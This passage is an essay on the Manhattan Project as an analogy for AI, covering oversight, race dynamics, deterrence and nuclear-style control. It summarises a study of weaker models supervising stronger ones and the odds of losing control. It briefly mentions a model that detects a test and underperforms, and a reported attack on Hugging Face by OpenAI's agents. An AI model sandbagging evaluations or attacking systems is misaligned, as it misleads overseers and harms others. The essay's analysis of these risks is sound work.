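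Rutherford's case is not a reason to distrust sceptics in general. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, and most physicists were right to dismiss it. Enthusiasts for AI have been wrong too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Anyone who cites Rutherford's case rather than Simon's has already assumed that the sceptics about AI are wrong.

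The story of Rutherford's mistake is also irrelevant to many current sceptics, because his mistake was about physics. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect AI to become very capable. They disagree with Russell mainly about what will happen after that, and their view depends on institutions and defences.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian in May 2025 that before building superintelligence, AI companies should calculate the probability that people will lose control of it. He called this probability the "Compton constant", a reference to the story of the burning atmosphere. He thought that if several companies agreed on the figure, their agreement would create political pressure for international safety rules.

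In "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" (2025), Tegmark and three of his students, Engels, Baek and Kantamneni, also tried to show how such a calculation might begin. They had weaker language models supervise stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player 400 points behind expects to win about one game in eleven. They then modelled a chain of supervisors, each overseeing a slightly stronger system. For a final system 400 points stronger than the first supervisor, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in the debate and between 9 and 14 per cent in the other games.

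Tegmark put the Compton constant, the probability that a race to build human-level AI ends in humans losing control, at more than 90 per cent. Games in which weaker AI models supervise stronger ones don't justify so high a figure for the real world. They suggest that supervision gets harder as the gap in ability grows, but companies can also restrict what a system may do, monitor it in other ways or decide not to build it.

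Tegmark is right to ask companies for a written calculation, because a company that only expresses confidence in its safety gives outsiders nothing to check. The physicists of the 1940s stated their assumptions about the atmosphere, so other scientists could test them.

The analogy fails when he asks for a probability, because the physicists' calculation did not provide one. They showed that the reaction would die out even under exaggerated assumptions, which they could do because they knew roughly how much energy each fusion could release. Nobody knows an equivalent upper limit for what a more capable AI system might do, so a company can't be sure that even an exaggerated estimate of the danger is high enough.

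A closer equivalent to the physicists' method is to give a model as much help as possible with a dangerous task and see whether it still falls far short. Developers can use the results in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough, which OpenAI introduced in 2026. Like the physicists' calculation, the test gives a margin rather than a percentage. It becomes less useful as models improve and the margin shrinks, and it can mislead if a model detects the test and performs below its ability.

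## Is building AI like the Manhattan Project?

Tegmark wanted AI companies to repeat a calculation that the bomb's physicists had made. Others compare AI researchers with the physicists themselves, and this comparison is the project claim. Its two parts, responsibility and rivalry, conflict in practice, because someone who believes a rival is close behind has a reason to keep building no matter how dangerous the technology seems.

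### The "Oppenheimer moment"

Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened in July 2023, less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Euronews (2023) quoted Nolan as saying that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this" as their Oppenheimer moment and were asking what scientists owe the world when their inventions may have unintended consequences. Nolan himself argued that innovators must stay accountable, at a time when Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike, partly over AI. He was more guarded in an interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that July, where he described atomic power as a unique danger to the world. Three years later, *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented his remark as a comment on how much change AI will bring, although Nolan had been talking about responsibility.

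AI researchers also know the history from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). Cory Weinberg wrote in The Information in August 2026 that it had become essential reading at Anthropic, where the employee book club ordered 100 copies and invited Rhodes to speak. Amodei counts it among his favourite books and has said that he identifies with Szilard. The choice makes sense, since both men warned about a technology while helping to build it. But Szilard never ran the Manhattan Project or sold weapons, whereas Amodei runs a company that sells AI.

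Rhodes doubts that AI is so exceptional. He told Weinberg that talk of AI destroying the world reminded him of earlier moral panics, such as the preachers who called coal the "devil's excrement". He thinks people slowly develop laws and customs around each new technology until it becomes an ordinary part of life. That may well happen with AI, but the bomb fits his argument poorly because the public learned of it only after Hiroshima.

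When people asked Geoffrey Hinton how he could work on something dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He had stopped saying this by May 2023, when he left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. Oppenheimer made the remark at his security hearing in 1954, while explaining why his objections to the hydrogen bomb had weakened once Teller and Ulam found a design that would work. He added that scientists argue about what to do with such a thing only after their technical success. His doubts came before the design, unlike in the usual story about Oppenheimer, where they come after he has built a weapon.

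### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

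Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make that decision alone.

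Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that "Jacob is correct here". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He shared Coxon's view of the danger but disagreed with him about whether to stay.

*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right.

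The press soon compared Coxon with Oppenheimer. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) opens with Oppenheimer reciting "Now I am become Death" at the first test and then spending his life warning against the bomb's use. Neither detail is reliable. Oppenheimer said in 1965 that the line had come into his mind, but his brother, who was there, remembered only something like "it worked". Oppenheimer also recommended small nuclear weapons for the defence of Western Europe in the early 1950s, which doesn't fit a life spent warning against their use. Coxon was an ordinary researcher who quit, and he has little in common with Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos until the bomb was finished and sat on the panel that endorsed its use.

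The following weekend, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents worried him because he thought that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

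Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei hoped that slowing development, without stopping it, would give researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

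In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is genuinely concerned but is the wrong person to set the pace. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent for his evaluators, but supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Karpf argues that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of what its employees earn will eventually apply for a job there. This is a strong objection to the first step as a voluntary measure, but it would be much weaker if a law required the evaluators and a public body paid them.

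Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved some way towards that, outlining legislation that included embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build such AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That optimism is Amodei's main reason for staying in the race.

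### Joseph Rotblat

Coxon resembles Joseph Rotblat more than any other scientist of the 1940s. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British mission in early 1944. He worked on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one and believed that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. In March 1944, by his own account, he heard General Groves say over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up its attempt, he asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve.

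Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), he explained why others had stayed. Many were curious whether their calculations were right and put off the moral question until after the test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to leave the decision to others.

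Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues the real reason, so they heard that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. Coxon, by contrast, could tell the whole world within minutes. Rotblat had more influence later, when he signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and helped found the Pugwash conferences, with which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

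Rotblat also had a clear condition for working on the bomb. He was there because of the threat from Germany, and once that threat disappeared, he had no reason to stay. AI researchers who say they are building a dangerous technology only because somebody worse would build it could name a similar condition, but they would find it harder to know when it no longer holds, because they have several rivals and no single event will remove them all.

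### Who controls the finished technology?

The dissenting scientists of 1945 had very little say over the bomb's use. The Franck Report and the Szilard petition did not stop it. When Oppenheimer told Truman in October 1945 that he felt he had blood on his hands, Truman was contemptuous and later called him a crybaby in a letter. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina regard this lack of influence as the one strong likeness between the bomb and AI. They argue that technical experts may build something that works, but the people in charge often pay little attention to the experts' views on how to use it.

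Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound responsibility. Both lessons are partly true. Frisch and Peierls did much to persuade governments to start building the bomb, but Franck's group could not convince the US government not to drop it. The disagreement among scientists also mattered, because Truman's advisers could ignore Franck and still follow other scientists' advice.

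Unlike the wartime laboratories, AI companies keep what they build. The army took the bombs away from Los Alamos, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can change, restrict or withdraw it, unless it has published the model for anyone to download. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, therefore compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She notes that a launch could kill huge numbers of people in half an hour, whereas releasing a model does harm only later, when people misuse it. Her comparison is about how few people make the decision, and it is reasonable on that point.

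A dispute in February 2026 tested how much control a company has. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to relax its conditions on military use or risk damage to its business (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*). According to Scientific American, Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then designated the company a "supply chain risk" (Amodei interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026), and President Trump ordered a six-month phase-out of its products.

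Torenberg (2026), a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, defended the government with a thought experiment in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*. In 1945, a private company called "McBombalds" has built the atomic bomb and offers it to Truman with a switch that disarms it near cities. Torenberg suggests that few people would want the company's directors to have more control over the bomb than the elected government. He argues that anyone who really thinks AI is like a nuclear weapon should therefore explain why its makers deserve that power.

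This is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts the magnitude claim, but the thought experiment differs from the real dispute in two ways. McBombalds has a monopoly, whereas OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to loosen safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, so Anthropic's refusal could not deny the government AI. Torenberg's imaginary company also forbids the main use of its weapon, while Anthropic was willing to support most military work. Forever Wars' *America Doesn’t Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To* harshly criticizes Anthropic from the other side, asking what it had expected when it took a Pentagon contract. The dispute resembled 1945 in that the builders could refuse to take part but could not prevent the use they objected to.

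Employees at AI companies may have more power than any one of them realises, because companies compete to hire them, whereas physicists at Los Alamos had no rival laboratory to join. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a petition against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he was back within days. But the OpenAI staff used their power to bring him back, not to slow AI development, and in 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

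### Is the comparison flattering?

People who call themselves Oppenheimers admit that they may be guilty, but they also claim a place in history. Stanislaw Ulam remembered von Neumann joking about the physicists that some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Weinberg links much of Anthropic's success to its employees' belief that they are playing a historic role.

The comparison can also make a choice look unavoidable. The familiar story, in which the science made the bomb inevitable and the scientists could only agonize over it afterwards, leaves out Rotblat and the physicists in Britain and America who declined to join in the first place. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain fission, refused an invitation to work on the bomb.

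None of this shows that a person who makes the comparison is wrong or insincere, which is a separate question from whether the warning also serves a company's commercial interests. A useful test is whether the comparison changes what the person does. It matters more when it leads someone to give up shares, publish a safety failure or support a law that binds their own company than when they only use it in an interview.

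### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

Other people treat the Manhattan Project as a model to copy. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", an essay arguing that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage and thought that start-ups could not protect their secrets from China. He concluded that the American government would have to take charge, and predicted that some form of government project would begin by 2027 or 2028.

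That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended what Gibbons quotes as "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely looked in the commission's report for evidence that China was running such a race and found very little. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the competition "Manhattan Project 2", and his department later posted on X that AI was the next Manhattan Project and "THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

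In a November 2025 executive order, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The programme is more modest than the comparison suggests. The order requires the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI to speed up work in fields such as energy and materials. It does not merge the AI companies or require anyone to build superintelligence.

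Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that the leading AI organisations, the intellectual property and the investment are all in private hands. A government that wanted a real Manhattan Project for AI would therefore have to take over an existing industry or pay to duplicate it, whereas in 1942 the army could build one from nothing.

### Five differences, seven years later

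Martin and Halina wrote in about 2019, when AI was much weaker, and listed five ways in which AI differed from the Manhattan Project. They argued first that physicists had understood fission before the project began, so money could go straight into engineering, while nobody understood the principles of intelligence. This overstates the difference a little. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from reactors emitted too many stray neutrons for the simple bomb design they had planned, and the laboratory had to reorganise to develop a much harder one. AI developers still lack a theory of intelligence, but they have learned that models improve fairly predictably when trained with more computing power and data. This predictability makes a crash programme a reasonable bet, but it does not show whether the result will be safe.

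The second difference, that the Manhattan Project had a definite goal, has held up better. Its first test showed that it had succeeded. There is still no agreed test for artificial general intelligence, so a government that ordered a crash programme to build it would have trouble deciding when to stop. When a language model met Turing's numerical standard in 2025, few people treated that as equivalent to the explosion in New Mexico.

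Martin and Halina also observed that war and emigration had gathered the world's experts in one country, where they worked towards one goal under military discipline. AI researchers work for competing firms and move between them, as Coxon did. This makes it harder to keep secrets and much harder to reach a single decision to stop.

Their comparison of spending is now out of date. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in prices at the time they wrote, and they found no AI project close to that size. In 2025 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $350 billion on capital investment, mostly on data centres. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American output in its most expensive year, which would be roughly $120 billion today. The four companies' spending is still not one coordinated project, because they are rivals and some of the money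 pays for ordinary cloud services.

The last difference was urgency. The physicists were terrified of a Nazi bomb, and Martin and Halina thought that no concern about AI was as great. Some people are now that afraid of AI, but their fear is of a different kind. Most scientists at Los Alamos feared the enemy's bomb, which gave them a reason to hurry. Hubinger fears what his own industry is making, which gives someone like him a reason to slow down as well as a reason not to let a more careless rival win.

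Martin and Halina preferred to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and governments regulated later. A forum post, *Notes on Dark Sun*, instead suggests the hydrogen bomb, the subject of Rhodes's second book on nuclear weapons. By then physicists had already created a powerful new technology and were making it much larger. America had a real rival in the Soviet Union, secrets were leaking, and a shortage of computing power slowed the work. This fits AI better than the Manhattan Project does, because both sides were actually building the weapon. The precedent is also discouraging, since neither country managed to refrain from building it.

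### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Even a country that could win an AI race might be stopped by its rivals before it finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence on this idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War principle that neither side would attack because the other could always destroy it in return.

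Their argument starts with one state trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. If the state succeeds and keeps control of the AI, it may gain weapons that can find submarines or stop missiles, leaving every other state at its mercy. If it loses control, the AI endangers everyone. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the attempt, whichever outcome they expect.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states also have the means to sabotage a large AI project. Spies can watch it, hackers can quietly spoil the training of a model, and as a last resort missiles can destroy a data centre. A state that understands this will not bid for dominance, because it will expect sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this situation already exists. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments spell out in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities,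 and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to avoid mistakes. They also recommend controls on AI chips to keep the technology from terrorists.

MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which it can do because some of its missiles would survive. MAIM requires a state to strike first, when its rival has done nothing except train a model. The closer precedents are attempts to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues mention one, the American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet damaged Iran's programme, but only briefly.

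Critics have mostly questioned whether the threat would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in "Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work" (2025) that states would struggle to track a rival's progress, had no clear threshold for justifying an attack, and could not be sure that sabotage would do more than delay the project. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raised similar doubts and warned that attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centres might start a war.

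Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" (2025) that deterrence does not need perfect information. Nuclear strategists also worked with vague red lines, and a state need only think sabotage likely enough to make a bid for dominance unattractive. This answers the complaint about vagueness but not the one about visibility. A missile launch is unmistakable, but if AI speeds up its own development, as Amodei believes it has begun to do, the decisive step may be faster research inside existing data centres that also serve ordinary customers.

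The threat also has not slowed anyone so far, since American and Chinese companies have both kept building more capable models. Defenders of MAIM can answer that nobody has yet made an open bid for dominance. If so, MAIM's central prediction is untested, and testing it would be extremely dangerous.

Both MAIM and the proposals for a Manhattan Project assume that AI development has something like a finishing line. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* disputes this. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world. But the strategic value of AI rises by degrees, so a country with slightly weaker AI still has most of the benefit. This describes AI well up to now, but it would no longer do so if the leader's AI improved itself so fast that a lead of a few months grew until nobody could close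 it.

### Can talk of a race create one?

In "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race exists. Governments that believe they are in one may cut short public debate, give up chances to cooperate and neglect safety. Their rivals then see them hurrying and conclude that they must hurry too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers and politicians to describe AI as a shared project with shared benefits.

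A mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), helps show how words could have this effect. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take. Taking less care makes a team faster but raises the chance that its AI causes a disaster. How much risk a team accepts depends partly on how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be.

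In an example with invented numbers, two teams are equally likely to win if both are careful, and the winner then has a 10 per cent chance of disaster. One team can raise its chance of winning to 80 per cent by cutting corners, but its own AI then has a 30 per cent chance of disaster. A safe victory for that team counts as 1 and a disaster as 0.

| Value of a safe victory by the rival | Expected value of being careful | Expected value of cutting corners |
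|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as a disaster) | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| 0.5 (half as good as winning) | 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.68 | 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65 |

A team does better by cutting corners if it regards its rival's victory as a catastrophe, but by being careful if it thinks that victory would be merely disappointing. Cutting corners raises the overall chance of disaster from 10 to 26 per cent. The technology is the same in both cases, so a speech that makes people dread the rival can by itself make the race more dangerous.

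Countries have started costly programmes before because of mistaken beliefs about a rival. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts thought that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles and urged a rush to catch up. A secret estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four such missiles, compared with about forty American ones. The army and navy had doubted the gap, but others ignored them. Countries may make similar mistakes about AI, because software is hard to inspect and, as the engineer Missy Cummings has argued, a country can easily fake progress.

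The obvious reply is that the rivalry in AI is real. In 2017 China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, and since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips. MPR News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing intensely with each other while trying to stay ahead of Chinese companies, a race that the Trump administration is keen to win. Telling people not to mention the rivalry would not end it, and a country that slowed down alone might fall behind.

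This rivalry is not necessarily a race to superintelligence. Companies clearly compete for customers, but there is much less public evidence that China's government has a crash programme like the one the American commission proposed. The two governments have also cooperated a little. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that accidents on either side are seen as a shared concern.

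### The race that Germany was not running

The Manhattan Project is the best test of the argument that a country should build a technology because it fears a rival will build it first. In June 1942 Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, and the physicists working on uranium estimated that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler decided against a full effort. The United States created the Manhattan Project that August. At the end of the war, Germany's last experimental reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch, had not sustained a chain reaction, let alone produced material for a bomb. When British officers told the captured German physicists about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, at first refused to believe it.

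The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that the scientists were right to press for the bomb, given what they knew in 1942. It also argues that better intelligence might have made the project unnecessary, and that without the American effort the Soviet Union could not have stolen its secrets and built its own bomb so soon. This is persuasive in hindsight, but at the time even a perfect spy in Speer's office could have reported only Hitler's latest decision, which Hitler might later have reversed.

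The case against the Manhattan Project is much stronger from late 1944. In November, an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found papers belonging to Carl von Weizsäcker, whose government connections had alarmed Einstein and Szilard in 1939. The papers showed that Germany was not close to having a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, told an army officer that the United States would now not need to use its own. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it. Common Dreams cites the fading German threat as a reason against a Manhattan Project for AI, because fear of a rival had justified the work, which then continued after that fear had faded. By then, the war with Japan had given the government another reason to continue.

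American leaders have underestimated rivals as well as overestimated them. They overestimated Germany in 1942 and the Soviet missile force in 1960, but they badly underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb made the same mistake. The record supports checking what a rival is doing both before and after the work begins.

A rival's progress is in one way easier to judge with AI, because anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, whereas Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago could not test a German reactor. But public models reveal nothing about secret ones, and knowing more about a rival does not always make a race safer. In a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that knew more about one another's progress took greater risks on average, since a team that knows a rival is close can work out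 how much safety it must sacrifice to stay ahead. Intelligence about a rival is most useful when it shows that the rival is far behind.

Amodei argues that if the leading developers slowed down together, they could gain time for safety research without giving up the American lead. People usually cite a rival as a reason to hurry, but Amodei treats a lead over the rival as a chance to slow down. This works only if the leading developers are willing to slow down when they learn how far ahead they are, and Groves's project did not slow down after documents found at Strasbourg showed that Germany was far behind.

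## Can AI be controlled as nuclear technology is?

If the leading AI developers agreed to slow down, or governments signed a treaty on AI, each party would need a way to check that the others were complying. Governments faced this problem with atomic energy in 1946 and took more than twenty years to find a partial solution. The control claim is that all or part of that solution would also work for AI.

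### The plan to own the atom

In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, led a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Most of its ideas came from five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. One of them, Oppenheimer, taught the others the physics. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published that March, rejected the obvious plan of letting every country run its own nuclear plants and sending inspectors to make sure nobody made bombs. The same plants could produce reactor fuel or explosive, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions.

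The consultants instead proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would license countries to run safer facilities, such as small research reactors. This arrangement would make cheating much easier to recognise. Since only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, any national uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would alarm other countries and still need perhaps a year to make bombs.

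Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added that any country breaking the rules must face certain punishment and could not use a Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would keep its bombs until the new system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy their bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. At the end of the year, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and the talks produced no agreement.

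In studies that Hatz reviewed, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the Baruch Plan's failure on Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, while Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet complaint was partly justified, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would have known how to make them even after giving them up. But Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, so a fairer plan probably would not have persuaded him.

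### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency, which would help countries use atomic energy for peaceful purposes. That agency, the IAEA, opened in Vienna in 1957. The historian Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable, turn attention away from its military side and shape the new world order.

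The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the IAEA much more to inspect. McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that the treaty came into force in 1970, some 25 years after the first bombs. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being but promised to work towards disarmament. The other members had to forgo the bomb and accept inspections in return for help with nuclear power. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this bargain became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

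Inspection is mostly accounting. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare the records with what they weigh and measure. They install cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits. They also wipe surfaces with cloths to collect tiny particles of uranium, whose isotopes show how far a plant has enriched it. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb in time for other countries to respond. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

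The system has failed in several ways. India, which had never signed the treaty, tested a bomb in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq had signed, but after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors found that it had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site where they had been checking only the material that Iraq declared. The IAEA has since gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in countries that agree to them. In North Korea in 1992, inspectors' measurements showed that the government had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but nobody managed to stop the violation for good. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

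Even so, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected in the 1960s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that dozens of countries could have built or acquired them, but only ten did, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its own. He also thinks Eisenhower's programme probably sped up the spread of weapons by sharing technology, although it produced many of the controls that later slowed that spread. The treaty has achieved less on disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads, expired in February 2026.

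### Proposals for an AI agency

In 1949 the computer scientist Edmund Berkeley proposed an international agency to inspect computers, but the idea attracted little attention until 2023. On 22 May 2023, six days after Sam Altman told senators that reactor licensing was a great analogy for AI, he and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The agency would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, while projects below that level would need no licence. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict their release. Companies could begin by adopting some of its rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law.

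António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting for governments to discuss it. Both are much weaker than the IAEA, and neither can carry out inspections. According to AI Frontiers, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also pointed to the IAEA when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer.

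The agency that OpenAI described would be considerably more powerful than the IAEA, which leaves reactor licensing to national regulators. An agency that could stop a company from releasing a product would be closer to an international version of those regulators, with a little of the power that the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed for an international atomic authority.

Altman and his colleagues also wrote that preventing superintelligence altogether would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might not work. The agency they proposed would face part of the same difficulty, because it could enforce a limit on every project above the threshold only if it found them all, including any that a government wanted to hide.

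### Are AI chips like uranium?

An agency can count only physical things, so most of these proposals depend on the specialised chips that companies use to train AI. The chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like uranium itself, although people often compare them to uranium. A centrifuge plant turns natural uranium into fuel or explosive, and a data centre turns text and other data into a trained model. Although the data centre is much like the plant, the trained model is a poor match for enriched uranium.

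Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are scarce because very few organisations can make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, using circuit-printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. By comparison, each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. AI Frontiers nevertheless argues that governments cannot withhold any AI input as they withhold plutonium, because smugglers have taken many advanced chips into China and Chinese companies will probably learn to make comparable ones. Control over chips is therefore incomplete and may not last, but the same is true of control over nuclear technology. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

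Time may be the bigger problem. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed twenty ways of monitoring or restricting chips. The ones a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip, are the least developed. He cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. The total, five and a half to eight years, is about as long as he expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated enough for such controls to work.

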